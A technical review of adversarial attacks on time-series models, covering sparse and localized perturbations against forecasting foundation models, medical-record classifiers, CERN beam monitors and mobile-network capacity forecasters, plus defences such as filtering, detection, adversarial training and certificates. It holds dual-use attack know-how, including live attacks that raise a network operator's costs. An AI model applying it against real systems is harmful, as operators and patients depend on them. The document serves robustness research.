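In 2025, Zhang and colleagues attacked six time-series foundation models on eight datasets covering road traffic, cloud computing, electricity use, electrical transformers, sales, weather, solar power and births. In the main tests, each model received 128 steps and forecast the next 8 to 48.

Their combined budget let the attacker alter at most a share r of the steps, by at most ε times the variance of the input. They tested both r and ε at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. By default, the altered steps were at the end of the window, so r = 0.25 covered the last 32 of the 128 steps and r = 1 covered all of them.

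The cap depends on the units of measurement unless the data are standardised first, because it is a multiple of the variance, which is in squared units. If a series has a standard deviation of 10, its variance is 100, and ε = 0.25 allows changes of up to 25, or 2.5 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the same ε allows changes of only 0.025 standard deviations. This affects comparisons between datasets more than comparisons between models, because all the models were tested on the same data.

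Zhang and colleagues used PGD on the four models that provide usable gradients and SimBA, a black-box random search, on all six. The table averages their results over the eight datasets, with the lowest and highest dataset in brackets. A value of 1 means that the attack doubled the forecast error:

| Model | Reads patches? | Increase in error, PGD | Increase in error, SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | Yes | 33.1 (14.6 to 48.8) | 2.24 (0.96 to 3.99) |
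| Moirai | Yes | 0.92 (0.31 to 1.63) | 0.40 (0.06 to 0.72) |
| UniTS | Yes | 0.47 (0.06 to 1.46) | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.23) |
| TimeMoE | No | 0.31 (0.04 to 0.81) | 0.77 (0.37 to 1.60) |
| TabPFN-TS | No | – | 1.35 (0.52 to 2.50) |
| Chronos | No | – | 0.43 (0.05 to 1.11) |

TimesFM was by far the most fragile model, although it was also among the most accurate without an attack. Taking patches as input can't explain its fragility, since Moirai and UniTS do so too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that UniTS benefited from training on several kinds of task, but they didn't test this separately.

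Some of the damage to TimesFM would be easy to notice. On solar power data, its average error rose from about a third of the average true value to roughly 18 times that value.

These figures are also weak evidence about attacks on a few steps, because they average over all 16 combinations of r and ε, and a quarter of those let the attacker change every step. Zhang and colleagues show the results for r = 0.25, the smallest share, only as curves without the numbers. Any change allowed at r = 0.25 is also allowed at a larger r, so the averages in the table are best treated as upper limits for the results at r = 0.25.

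A linear forecaster gives a rough idea of how far below the limit the true figure might be. If its weights never increase with distance into the past, altering the last quarter of the window shifts the forecast by 40% to 100% of the average shift over the four shares. The figure is 40% when all steps matter equally and 100% when only the last quarter matters. For TimesFM, this would mean an increase of 13 to 33 times the original error, but this is only a guess because TimesFM isn't linear. The last quarter is also still a long run of 32 steps.

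### Steps near the forecast horizon

To find the most sensitive steps, Zhang and colleagues computed the gradient for each input and recorded the 25 steps where it was largest. If location made no difference, each of the 128 steps would appear about 20% of the time, but steps near the end of the window appeared much more often. Moirai was also sensitive at the same positions across datasets, which the researchers suspect is due to its use of patches.

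Even an ideal forecaster would often be most sensitive to recent steps. If a series is a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus unpredictable noise, the best forecast is the last value. Altering that one step by ε moves the whole forecast by ε, and altering every step by up to ε would not move it further. But if a model forecasts a series with a daily cycle by copying each of the next 24 hourly values from a day earlier, altering three steps changes only three hours of the forecast.

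In TimesFM, changes at the end of the window seem to affect the end of the forecast about as much as the start. When Zhang and colleagues used PGD to try to shift just one quarter of the forecast, it closed 27% of the gap to the target for the first quarter and 29% for the last. Attacks on the whole forecast worked better, closing 58% of the gap when the target was an upside-down version of the forecast and 78 to 80% when it was a steady drift.

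Longer windows also seemed to make the models more fragile. With r = 0.5, increasing the window from 128 to 512 steps raised the error under PGD more than sevenfold. But r is a share of the window, so the number of altered steps also rose, from 64 to 256. A longer window may also have a larger variance, which would raise the cap. A fairer test would keep the number of altered steps and the cap fixed.

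The sevenfold increase is a little surprising if recent steps matter most, since most of the extra altered steps were further from the forecast. Zhang and colleagues still report both patterns in the December 2025 revision of their study. Either distant steps matter more than the gradients indicate, or the models become more sensitive when given more history. Zhang and colleagues also found that attacks designed for one model worked poorly on others.

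### A large gradient isn't a successful attack

The evidence on which time steps are most sensitive comes from counting large gradients, not successful attacks. Gradients alone would make TimeMoE look more resistant than it is. PGD, which follows gradients, raised its error by an average of 31%, while SimBA, which ignores them, raised it by 77% and did more damage on all eight datasets. TimeMoE sends each input through a selection of smaller networks, and Zhang and colleagues think that switching between these networks disrupts the gradient.

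SimBA may also have changed the input differently, by adding wavelets (short wave-like patterns that can cover many steps at once). This version worked best in tests, doing more damage than the version that changed one step at a time.

Showing that the end of the window is the best place to attack requires running the same attack at different locations, with the same k and ε. *Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Foundation Models via Causal Tracing* (Achar, 2026) divides a 1,024-step input to TimesFM 2.5 into four segments and attacks the one with the highest gradient sensitivity. This avoids assuming that the last segment is best, but it still relies on the gradient to choose the segment, and each segment is 256 steps long.

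### Recent measurements in medical records

The preference for recent steps appeared in an early attack on a medical classifier. In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) trained an LSTM to predict whether intensive care patients would die in hospital. They wanted to find the measurements where a small error could change the prediction, so that staff could check those more carefully. Each of their 37,559 records contained 19 measurements, such as heart rate and blood sodium, over 48 hourly steps.

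The attack minimised

max(score for the current label − score for the other label, 0) + λ‖δ‖₁,

where the second term is an ℓ1 penalty. After each update, the attack reset small changes to zero. The researchers tried several values of λ for each patient and chose the result with the best balance between few changes and small ones. These perturbations are scattered.

The attack changed recent measurements more often than older ones, but respiratory rate, blood oxygen and sodium tended to be more sensitive earlier in the record. The most effective direction of change could also vary with time. In two example patients, raising sodium several hours before the prediction pushed the LSTM towards "alive", while raising it in the final hour pushed it towards "deceased". Changes in the same direction at successive time steps could therefore partly cancel each other out.

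For more than half the patients the LSTM had correctly labelled "alive", the attack changed the label to "deceased" by altering 3% of the record, with no value changing by more than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. That 3% is about 27 of 912 values, which could fall in as few as two time steps or as many as 27. Changing "deceased" to "alive" was harder.

The way Sun and colleagues prepared the data may exaggerate the preference for recent hours. Half the patients had no more than 32 hours of data, so the researchers added placeholder values at the start to reach 48. If the LSTM ignores the placeholders, attacking those hours has no effect, and a count over all patients will favour later hours however the model treats the real data. But maps for individual patients showed the same pattern, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. A patient's latest condition may also be the best guide to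 whether they will survive.

They also filled gaps in the data with the patient's average for that measurement, so altering a single real sodium test would slightly change every filled-in sodium value. An attacker with access to the original records couldn't always make the isolated hourly changes that the attack assumes.

### Do other classifiers favour recent steps?

Wang and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they changed the same number of steps at each end of the input. They used small images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, and gave each model the pixels one at a time as a sequence of 1,024 steps. They then added random noise to the first or last 32 steps, which is the top or bottom row of the image. The table shows the share classified correctly:

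| Model | No noise | Noise in first 32 steps | Noise in last 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4% | 65.8% | 12.6% |
| RWKV | 47.4% | 46.6% | 15.0% |
| H3 | 65.4% | 65.4% | 56.9% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 44.7% | 53.5% |

The three models that carry a state forward were much more sensitive to changes at the end of the sequence. Corrupting 3% of the input there reduced Mamba's accuracy almost to chance, while the same amount of noise at the start barely affected it. In all three models, the prediction came from an extra token placed after the last pixel, which gave late pixels the shortest route to the output.

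The transformer was more sensitive at the start. Wang and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that transformers tend to gather information in their first few tokens. The four models received the same images, so a more informative top or bottom row can't explain why their most sensitive time steps differ.

These were sequences of pixels rather than sensor readings, and the noise was random. An attacker who optimised the changes could do more damage at either end of the sequence, and the difference between the ends might be larger or smaller than with random noise.

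The best location to attack may depend on what the attacker puts there. In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced 25% or 47% of an image's pixels with pixels from the class they wanted the model to predict. The models that carry a state forward were again much easier to fool at the end. The transformer had been more sensitive to noise at the start, but in this test attacks at the start and end had similar success rates.

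## What happens when the data are normalised and the window slides?

Many models never receive the raw readings of a series. A preprocessing step first normalises each input window by subtracting the window's own mean, μ, and dividing by its own standard deviation, σ:

z(t) = (x(t) − μ) / σ.

Normalising each window helps a model cope with a series that drifts to a new level. *NoRIN* (2026) describes this step as near-universal in modern forecasters, which reverse it by multiplying the forecast by the window's standard deviation σ and adding its mean μ. But every normalised value depends on all the raw values in the window, so a change to one time step can alter the whole input.

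### How one altered value changes the others

Suppose a window of 100 steps has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker raises one value from 0 to 5. The mean rises to 0.05. The average squared value rises from 1 to 1.25, so the standard deviation becomes √(1.25 − 0.05²), or about 1.117. Normalisation then shifts the other 99 values too:

| Raw value | Normalised, before the attack | Normalised, after the attack |
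|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.04 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.94 |
| −2 | −2 | −1.84 |
| Altered step, 0 raised to 5 | 0 | 4.43 |

Only a value equal to −0.43 would stay the same. The attacker altered one step, but the model receives a dense perturbation with a tall peak. The peak accounts for about 94% of the perturbation's squared size, and the other values typically move by about 0.11.

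A larger change affects the rest of the window more. If the attacker raises the value to 50, the standard deviation rises to about 5.1, and the variation in the other 99 values shrinks to a fifth. The changed value can't exceed √99, or about 9.95, after normalisation, however high the attacker raises it. Normalisation therefore limits the height of a spike, but an attacker with no amplitude cap can still use a large spike to flatten the other values.

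Normalisation also weakens the protection that a convolutional network gets from a short receptive field. Twelve altered readings may directly affect only 24 positions in the last layer, but the resulting shift in μ and σ affects every position.

An attacker can keep the change local by choosing values that leave μ and σ unchanged. The altered readings must then have the same sum and the same sum of squares as the originals. With two altered steps, the only way to do this is to swap their values. With three, the solutions form a circle unless the original values are all equal, and altering more steps leaves more freedom.

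For a linear forecaster that reverses the normalisation, the standard deviation cancels out:

forecast = σ Σₜ w(t) z(t) + μ = Σₜ w(t) x(t) + (1 − Σₜ w(t)) μ.

For a linear forecaster, the mean μ cancels only if the weights add up to 1. Otherwise, changing even a step with zero weight can change the forecast, because that step contributes to μ. If the forecaster is nonlinear or adds a constant before reversing the normalisation, the forecast also depends on the standard deviation σ.

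Natural outliers can cause the same kind of problem. Fu and Yang (2025), in *Noise or Signal?*, tested a linear forecaster on electricity data with and without this normalisation. For forecasts of the next 96 steps, normalisation raised the mean squared error from 13.3 to 104.0, which they attribute to outliers that distorted μ and σ. Replacing μ and σ with the median and a median-based measure of spread reduced the error to 12.9. The mean absolute error only doubled, from 0.40 to 0.78, so a few very bad forecasts probably produced most of the increase in squared error. Normalisation often helped on another dataset. An attacker could create such outliers deliberately, choosing their timing and size.

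### Attacks that match no possible signal

Researchers sometimes compute an attack directly on normalised data. The altered window may not correspond to any raw signal, because a normalised window always has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and changing only one value shifts the mean away from 0. Normalising the window again corrects this but changes the other values, and the attack may stop working. Fink and colleagues prove that every amplitude cap, however small, allows some of these impossible perturbations.

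The CERN classifier normalises each monitor's readings separately, then pads the start of any short window with zeros to reach 630 steps. An attack that changes those zeros alters padding rather than measurements.

Fink and colleagues avoided both problems by including the preprocessing in the attack. They wrote the altered signal for each monitor as

x̂ = x + σ(x) × (ε_shared u_shared + ε_own u_own),

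where every entry of u lies between −1 and 1. Both monitors use the same u_shared, which represents disturbances in the beam, while each has its own u_own for electronic noise. PGD adjusts u, and its gradients pass back through the padding and normalisation to the raw signal. In the main tests, ε_shared was 0.10 and ε_own was 0.02, so no reading could change by more than 12% of its monitor's standard deviation in that window.

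The researchers ran PGD on 296 test windows with two software libraries, Foolbox and ART. They also tried versions that ignored parts of the preprocessing, then checked every result on the real pipeline. The table shows the share of windows on which the attack failed:

| What the attack took into account | Library | Failed, by the attack's own count | Failed, on the real pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
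| All preprocessing | Foolbox | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| All preprocessing | ART | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Padding, but μ and σ held fixed | ART | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| Normalisation, but padding open to change | ART | 71.6% | 91.9% |
| Neither, with one cap on normalised data | Foolbox | 9.5% | 76.7% |

When PGD could change the padding, it appeared to fool the classifier on 28% of windows, but only 8% of windows were still misclassified on the real pipeline. The version of PGD that followed the preprocessing fooled the classifier on 16%. Letting PGD change the padding therefore made the classifier look more fragile than it was and made PGD miss attacks that would have worked.

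The gap is even larger in the last row, where the apparent success rate is 90% and the real one is 23%. The real rate is slightly above the 21% for the full attack in the same library. The final check covered the padding and each monitor's cap, but apparently not the link between the monitors, so it may have accepted some changes that the threat model rules out.

Fink and colleagues then fine-tuned the classifier by continuing its training on windows that PGD had altered. This made the attack fail more often at all three sizes they tested:

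| Largest change, as a share of the standard deviation | Attack failed, original classifier | Attack failed, fine-tuned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 87.2% | 91.9% |
| 12% | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| 24% | 39.2% | 57.8% |

Accuracy without an attack rose from 93.9% to 94.3%, which is one more window classified correctly out of 296. The gain at the largest size is substantial, but the attack still succeeded on about 42% of windows. Training and testing both used dense perturbations, so these results don't show whether fine-tuning would help against a few larger changes.

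### One short run in 131 windows

A model that monitors a live stream usually makes a new prediction each time the window moves forward. An altered reading that is still in the window continues to affect these predictions after the attacker has stopped.

If a 128-step window moves one step at a time, a run of four altered steps appears in 128 + 4 − 1 = 131 windows. The run enters at the newest end and moves one place toward the oldest end with each prediction. The first three windows and the last three contain only part of it, and the other 125 contain all of it. If the window moves 32 steps at a time, the run appears in four or five windows.

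An attacker therefore can't keep a short run at the position in the window where the model is most sensitive. If a forecaster responds mainly to its last 12 steps, the run has a strong direct effect in only 15 of the 131 windows. To keep those steps altered in every window, the attacker would have to change each new reading as it arrived, which would make the perturbation dense. With normalisation, the run can still affect the other windows a little by shifting μ and σ.

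The run's movement through the window also matters for models that divide it into patches. With 16-step patches, the run falls inside one patch in 104 of the 125 windows that contain all of it and straddles two in the other 21. An attack that works by changing a single patch as much as possible may fail for three consecutive predictions, then work again.

Fink and colleagues' localized attack on one CERN scan produced a false label at 16 neighbouring window positions. This matters because CERN's operators follow the class probabilities through a whole scan and might ignore a single odd label. In the test, overlapping windows had to share the same altered readings, so each new window could differ from the last only by dropping its oldest reading and adding a new one.

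The label changed smoothly from "channeling" to "partial well" in that stretch, while the rest of the scan looked unchanged. This qualitative test on one trace shows that such an attack is possible, but gives no success rate. Fink and colleagues don't state how many readings changed, and they optimised the perturbation with the whole scan available.

### One change for each moment

Most attacks treat each window separately. If a 128-step window moves one step at a time, the reading from 10:00 appears in 128 windows. The attacks on two consecutive windows may require opposite changes to that reading, such as +ε in one and −ε in the next, but an attacker who tampers with the sensor can produce only one value for 10:00.

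The contradiction disappears if the attacker controls the connection between the stored data and the model, and the system resends the whole window for every prediction. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi, 2023) separately considers an attacker who can alter each reading only once and one who can alter it again in every window. The second attacker is at least as strong as the first.

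*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) deals with the first case. It requires a single change p(t) for each moment t, shared by all the windows that contain it. To find this change, the attack adds up the gradients from those windows:

g(t) = Σᵢ ∂Lᵢ/∂x(t),

where Lᵢ is the forecast error for window i. It then moves p(t) in the direction given by the sign of g(t), with some momentum from earlier rounds, and clips it to 10% of the original reading. The tests used ten rounds.

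The sum works like a weighted vote. Suppose 96 windows contain a reading, and changing it moves each window's forecast error up or down by one unit. If raising the reading worsens 60 forecasts and lowering it worsens the other 36, the attack raises it. The total error then grows by 60 − 36 = 24 units, compared with 96 if the attack could change the reading separately in each window.

The researchers tested four forecasters that took 96 steps as input and predicted the next 96. They also adapted older attacks by choosing, for each moment, one of the conflicting values at random. The table shows the increase in mean squared error for one forecaster, TimesNet, on road traffic data:

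| Attack | Separate values for each window | One value per moment |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86% | 3.8% |
| PGD | 60% | 2.8% |
| Summed gradients | – | 15.5% |

Requiring consistency removed most of the damage. The new attack did much better than the adapted ones, but the adapted ones resolved conflicts crudely, by choosing a value at random. Averaged across all four forecasters, the new attack raised the error by 10.9% on transformer data, 25.7% on electricity use and 9.5% on road traffic. The best adapted attacks raised it by 6.4%, 8.4% and 3.1%.

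These perturbations are dense, since the attack may change every reading by up to 10%. The update as printed multiplies each move by the reading itself instead of its absolute value, which would push negative readings in the wrong direction. Judging by the errors, the data seem to have been standardised, which would make many readings negative, so the software may use a corrected version of the update.

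Summing gradients could also work for a short run. The attacker would set p(t) to zero outside the chosen steps and add up the gradients from every window that contains at least one of those steps. For a four-step run in a single-channel series with a 128-step window, each update would take 131 gradients, one per window, but would adjust only four values.

### Acting before the rest of the data arrive

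A consistent perturbation can still be impossible to produce in real time. To choose the change at one moment, the summed-gradient attack uses windows that end as many as 95 steps later and the true values for the 96 steps after each window. Only someone editing a stored record could have all this data.

The live attacker has to choose between acting early and waiting for more information. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, studied this trade-off with a classifier that recognises spoken commands in one-second recordings. The attacker could add five bursts of noise, each an unbroken 0.01 seconds, anywhere in the recording. The perturbation as a whole was therefore scattered, and it covered 5% of the recording.

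The shape and loudness of the bursts were fixed, so the attacker chose only when to emit them. When the complete recording was available, differential evolution found timings that succeeded up to 90.5% of the time. Gong and colleagues then trained a recurrent network to imitate those timings as the sound arrived. Every 0.01 seconds, the network updated its estimates of the five best moments and emitted a burst if one was due. This live attack succeeded up to 43.5% of the time.

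The live attack's lack of access to the rest of the recording probably explains only part of the difference. Its bursts missed the target times by an average of 0.114 seconds. The network's estimates were still off by 0.109 seconds when it was given the whole recording, so most of the timing error arose because the network imitated the original search imperfectly. That search was hard to imitate because it was partly random and could give different results for the same recording.

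In *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil apply the same limits to a model that forecasts how much capacity a mobile network will need in the next interval, based on the last six traffic measurements. The attacker can't change past measurements, but can change the current one by connecting devices that send data or disconnecting devices that normally do.

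At each step, the attacker

1. estimates the next interval's traffic;
2. queries the model with the current measurement unchanged, raised by ε and lowered by ε;
3. uses the estimate to calculate the network operator's cost for each forecast, and makes the change with the highest cost, if either change would raise it.

Traffic is scaled so that 1 is the highest traffic in the training data. On this scale, the operator's cost is zero when the forecast is 0.1 above demand. The cost rises slowly as the forecast goes higher, but climbs quickly to 1 as the forecast falls toward demand, because too little capacity breaks the operator's service agreements.

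A poor estimate can therefore make the attack backfire. Suppose the model forecasts 0.50, and the attacker expects demand of 0.42 and can move the forecast by 0.05 either way. Lowering the forecast to 0.45 should raise the cost from 0.2 to 0.7. But if demand turns out to be 0.35, the same change reduces the cost from 0.05 to zero.

On traffic data from 25 areas of central Milan, the attack raised the average cost from 0.13 to 0.31, with changes of up to 10% of peak traffic. The share of intervals with too little capacity rose from 2.9% to 10.5%. If the attacker had known the future exactly, the cost would have risen to about 3 times its original level instead of 2.4 times. On a second dataset, the cost rose only from 0.13 to 0.23, mainly because fewer of the original forecasts were just above demand.

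Miermont and colleagues simulated the attacker's estimates by adding random errors to the true future values. A real forecaster might make the same mistake many times in a row, so these results may overstate the attack's success. The attack changes one measurement at a time but can do so at every interval. After six intervals, it may have changed every value in the model's window, so the perturbation can be dense. When the attack stops, the altered measurements leave the window one by one, and the cost falls back toward its original level over the next few forecasts.

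Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues, whose INTARG attack is also live, measure the error only at the moments of attack, so they miss any lasting effect on later forecasts. Their largest factor, 2.42, compares this error with that of a less selective attack, not with the error without an attack. INTARG chooses moments when the prediction interval is wide, and forecasts at those moments may be worse even without an attack. Their tables don't give the error at the same moments without an attack, so it isn't clear how much of the difference the altered readings caused.

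## Can such changes be detected, filtered out or certified against?

The simplest way to remove a short burst is a median filter, which replaces each value with the median of the 2m + 1 values centred on it. On a flat signal, a burst of up to m steps disappears because every window still contains at least m + 1 unaltered values. A flat-topped burst of m + 1 steps or more passes through unchanged, because altered values are the majority in every window centred on one of its steps. A filter of width 25 therefore removes a 12-step burst but leaves a 13-step one intact. A moving average of the same width would lower the 12-step burst to about half its height and spread it over 36 steps.

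Scattered changes are easier to filter out. If no three consecutive steps contain more than one altered step, a filter of width 3 removes all the changes from a flat signal, however many there are.

Real signals are rarely flat, and on a steady slope a burst of k steps can still shift a filtered value by up to k times the rise per step. The filter also removes genuine short events. The main spike of a heartbeat lasts roughly 0.1 seconds, or 30 steps in a recording with 300 steps per second. The filter would need a width of 61 steps to remove a false burst of that length, and it would flatten the real spikes too.

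Bursts at the end of the input window, where forecasters are often most sensitive, are the hardest to filter out because no later values are available. With m = 12, a filter that uses only the last value and the m values before it removes a final burst of at most 6 steps. Waiting for 12 more readings would solve this but delay the forecast. Filtering also has to come before normalisation, which would otherwise spread the burst's effect to every other value.

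### Are sparse changes harder to detect?

A detector tries to flag altered series instead of repairing them. Ding and colleagues found sparse changes much harder to detect than dense ones. On one network, the detection rate was 90.9% for dense changes and 6.8% for sparse ones. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues report that their selective attack was harder to detect than the baseline. But *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, from December 2025, found sparse changes slightly easier to detect.

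Its detector, ILID, relies on the fact that time-series foundation models accept inputs of different lengths. It works as follows:

1. Split the input into shorter series, for example by taking every fourth step, starting from the first, second, third and fourth steps in turn.
2. Make a forecast from each of these subsamples.
3. Calculate the correlation between each pair of forecasts and average the results.
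4. Flag the input if the average is below a threshold, chosen so that about 1% of a set of clean series would fall below it.

Subsamples of a clean series should give similar forecasts. An attacker tunes a perturbation to the full series, so the perturbation's effect should vary from one subsample to another.

The main tests used three electricity datasets and DGA, the dense attack that resembles random jitter:

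| Forecaster | Attacks missed | False alarms on clean series |
|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | 0–7.3% | 0–5.2% |
| Time-LLM | 0.9–8.7% | 1.0–7.2% |
| TimesFM | 0–1.9% | 0–3.9% |

ILID also missed at most 1% of white-box attacks on TimesFM, even though the strongest of these, PGD, raised the average error from 0.257 to 0.665, whereas DGA raised it to 0.425. About 30% of the attacks that escaped detection hadn't made the forecast worse, but one tripled the error. The researchers don't report how often ILID would flag ordinary noise of the same size, so it may partly be detecting jitter.

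The sparse attack altered 40% of the 256 input steps and did nearly as much damage as the dense attack, with an average error of 0.403. ILID missed 1.0% of the sparse attacks and 1.9% of the dense ones, with 5.8% false alarms for both. These percentages fit a test set of 103 series, which would make the difference in misses a single series. The researchers attribute it to the larger change at each altered step, which means that leaving some of these steps out of a subsample affects its forecast more. That is plausible, but a difference of one series is hardly evidence for it.

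The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Ding and colleagues gave their attacks the same amplitude cap, while the ILID test compared attacks that did similar damage. In a linear model that weights all steps equally, altering 40% of the steps under the same cap gives an ℓ2 norm 37% smaller than altering all of them. To do the same damage, each change must be 2.5 times as large, which makes the norm 58% larger than when all steps are altered. Either kind of attack could therefore score higher on a detector that measures ℓ2 size, depending on whether the comparison fixes the cap or the damage.

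The choice of steps matters too. If a sparse attack alters a share q of the steps, and those steps carry a share s of the model's total weight, it can do the same damage as a dense attack with a norm √q/s times the dense attack's. With q = 0.4, the sparse attack has the smaller norm only if its steps carry more than 63% of the weight. Ding and colleagues' attack searches for influential steps, which helps reduce the norm it needs.

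ILID might do worse against a localized perturbation. When it takes every fourth step, four consecutive altered steps fall one in each subsample, so the forecasts may all shift in the same way. Four altered steps spaced four apart would all fall in one subsample and leave the other three clean. Correlation also doesn't change when a whole forecast moves up or down by a constant. In one test, replacing correlation with a measure of distance cut the share of missed attacks from 6.8% to 1.0%.

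The ILID paper describes its sparse attack as adaptive, meaning that the attacker knows about the defence, but the attack didn't try to keep the subsamples' forecasts similar. An attacker could add that goal and average over the different ways ILID might split the series. ILID's random choices would make this harder, but not impossible.

### Attacks that also mislead explanations

A person may also review a suspicious prediction, and some systems help by highlighting the time steps that contributed most to it. If a heart recording is labelled abnormal because of a stretch between heartbeats, the reviewer has a reason to doubt the label.

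Dense attacks tend to disturb these explanations. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* proves that, under certain conditions, a single dense update spreads importance outside the region that the explanation should highlight, by an amount that grows with the number of values outside that region.

The attack it proposes, TSEF, avoids this by concentrating the changes. It first learns a mask by testing which parts of the series, when set to zero, move both the label and the explanation toward the attacker's targets. One penalty keeps the mask sparse, and another, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring mask values, favours connected segments. TSEF then strengthens or weakens frequencies inside those segments. The attacker needs full knowledge of the classifier and the program that produces the explanation.

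On a synthetic dataset called LowVar, TSEF produced the chosen wrong label 84.8% of the time and PGD 84.6%. The explanations matched the correct region much more closely with TSEF (0.845 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with PGD (0.258). On another synthetic dataset, with several channels, the scores were 0.661 for TSEF and 0.484 for PGD.

A plausible explanation is therefore poor evidence that nobody has tampered with the series. However, TSEF doesn't strictly limit k. Its sparsity penalty pulls each mask value toward a preset rate, such as 0.3, so the segments could cover much of the series.

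### Training against sparse changes

Adversarial training generates attacks during training and teaches the model to give the right output despite them. Fink and colleagues' fine-tuning on attacked windows helped at CERN, but those attacks were dense. Training against sparse attacks is harder because each training example requires a search for good time steps to alter.

Adversarial training can fail if the search for each training attack is cut short. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) used Sparse-PGD to train classifiers of small colour photographs, then tested them against a set of strong attacks that altered 20 pixels per image. Training with 20 attack steps per example gave 36.2% accuracy on the attacked images, compared with 0.0% when training used only one step.

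The one-step classifier learned to resist only the weak attack used in training. It classified 90.4% of images correctly after that attack, compared with 77.5% of unaltered ones. Scaling down the attack's changes didn't produce successful attacks either. The stronger attacks altered very different pixels, so Zhong and colleagues conclude that the main problem was the location of the one-step attack's changes, not their size.

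Their remedy makes the training loss change less abruptly. The classifier learns from probabilities for each class instead of a single correct label, and from a mixture of clean and attacked images. With added random noise, this raised accuracy under attack to 63.0%. The best 20-step version reached 65.5% but took over five hours to train instead of 50 minutes.

A similar failure could occur with time series if a defender trained only on bursts at the end of the window. The model might learn to resist those but remain vulnerable to bursts elsewhere. The remedy may be simpler for localized attacks, because there are few enough runs of consecutive time steps that training can pick them at random or test them all.

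Liu, Park and colleagues tested two defences for forecasting models against their indirect attack, which limits the number of altered series rather than time steps. The first, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages the forecasts. The second, mini-max, alternates between training an attacker, which learns which series to alter and how, and a forecaster, which learns to predict well despite the changes. This training assumes no knowledge of how many series the real attacker will alter or which forecast it will target.

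The table gives the forecast loss, where lower is better, for the two versions of the attack:

| Dataset | Attack | Series altered | No defence | Smoothing | Mini-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Ranked series | 1 | 0.341 | 0.283 | 0.299 |
| Electricity | Ranked series | 9 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| Electricity | Random draw | 1 | 0.436 | 0.594 | 0.494 |
| Electricity | Random draw | 9 | 1.032 | 0.892 | 0.647 |
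| Road traffic | Ranked series | 9 | 0.464 | 0.424 | 0.197 |
| Road traffic | Random draw | 9 | 0.408 | 0.338 | 0.191 |

Mini-max worked better when the attacker altered many series. On road traffic data, it removed nearly all the damage, measured against its loss of 0.184 without an attack. On electricity data, both defences made the random-draw attack on one series more harmful. Smoothing's underlying model was also trained on noisy data, and smoothing often did little better than that training alone.

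*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) reports that adversarial training with attacks constrained by a detector reduced error under attack by at most 10%. It also reports that attacks that don't use the model caused at least 33% more error than PGD with a small step size. A defence that performs well against weak PGD may therefore be much less robust than it seems.

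### Certificates from short visible blocks

A stronger attack can overturn any of these test results. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no permitted change to a particular input can alter the output. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, developed a certificate for images that covers attacks able to change every pixel inside a small square. Their method extends naturally to attacks that change an unbroken run of time steps.

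Suppose a series has 128 steps. A classifier predicts a class from 16 consecutive steps, with the rest hidden. It does this once for each of the 128 possible starting points, wrapping around from the end of the series to the beginning. The final prediction is the class it predicted most often.

If an attacker alters a run of k steps, only the blocks that overlap the run can change their votes. With blocks of length s, there are k + s − 1 of these, so a 4-step run touches 4 + 16 − 1 = 19 blocks. Each changed vote can take one from the leading class and give one to a rival, which reduces the lead by two. The attack therefore can't change the result if

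lead > 2(k + s − 1) = 38.

With two classes and no abstentions, the guarantee requires the leading class to have at least 84 of the 128 votes. It holds however large the altered values are, because the proof assumes that the attacker controls every vote from the 19 blocks.

Four scattered steps can touch 4 × 16 = 64 blocks. This is enough to turn a unanimous vote into a 64–64 tie, so no lead is large enough to rule out an attack. Shorter blocks make the certificate easier to obtain:

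| Block length | Blocks touched by a 4-step run | Lead needed | Blocks touched by 4 scattered steps | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | More than 14 | Up to 16 | More than 32 |
| 8 | 11 | More than 22 | Up to 32 | More than 64 |
| 16 | 19 | More than 38 | Up to 64 | None is enough |
| 32 | 35 | More than 70 | Up to 128 | None is enough |

But a classifier that receives very short blocks will make more mistakes, so it may never reach the required lead. Some classes can't be recognised from a short block. Atrial fibrillation, for example, makes the intervals between heartbeats irregular, which is visible only over several beats. Levine and Feizi let the classifier abstain when a block contains nothing useful, but this doesn't help if no block contains enough information to identify the class.

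An older defence shows the classifier randomly chosen positions instead of a block. If it receives 16 random steps out of 128, they have about a 42% chance of including at least one of four altered steps, wherever those are. The result is then safe if one class wins more than 92% of the votes. Unlike voting over 16-step blocks, this can certify against scattered changes. However, there are about 9 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose the visible steps, so the defender has to estimate the vote from a sample. Isolated steps also usually give the classifier less information than a continuous stretch. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) also provides certificates against a limited number of altered values and tests them on images and molecules.

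Levine and Feizi's best version for images kept a vertical band of pixels visible, so an image's columns were much like time steps. On small colour photographs, it classified 83.8% of images correctly without an attack, and 57.6% both correctly and with a certificate against 5 × 5 patches. The previous method achieved 47.8% and 30.3%. On larger photographs, the new method certified only 13.9% against 42 × 42 patches.

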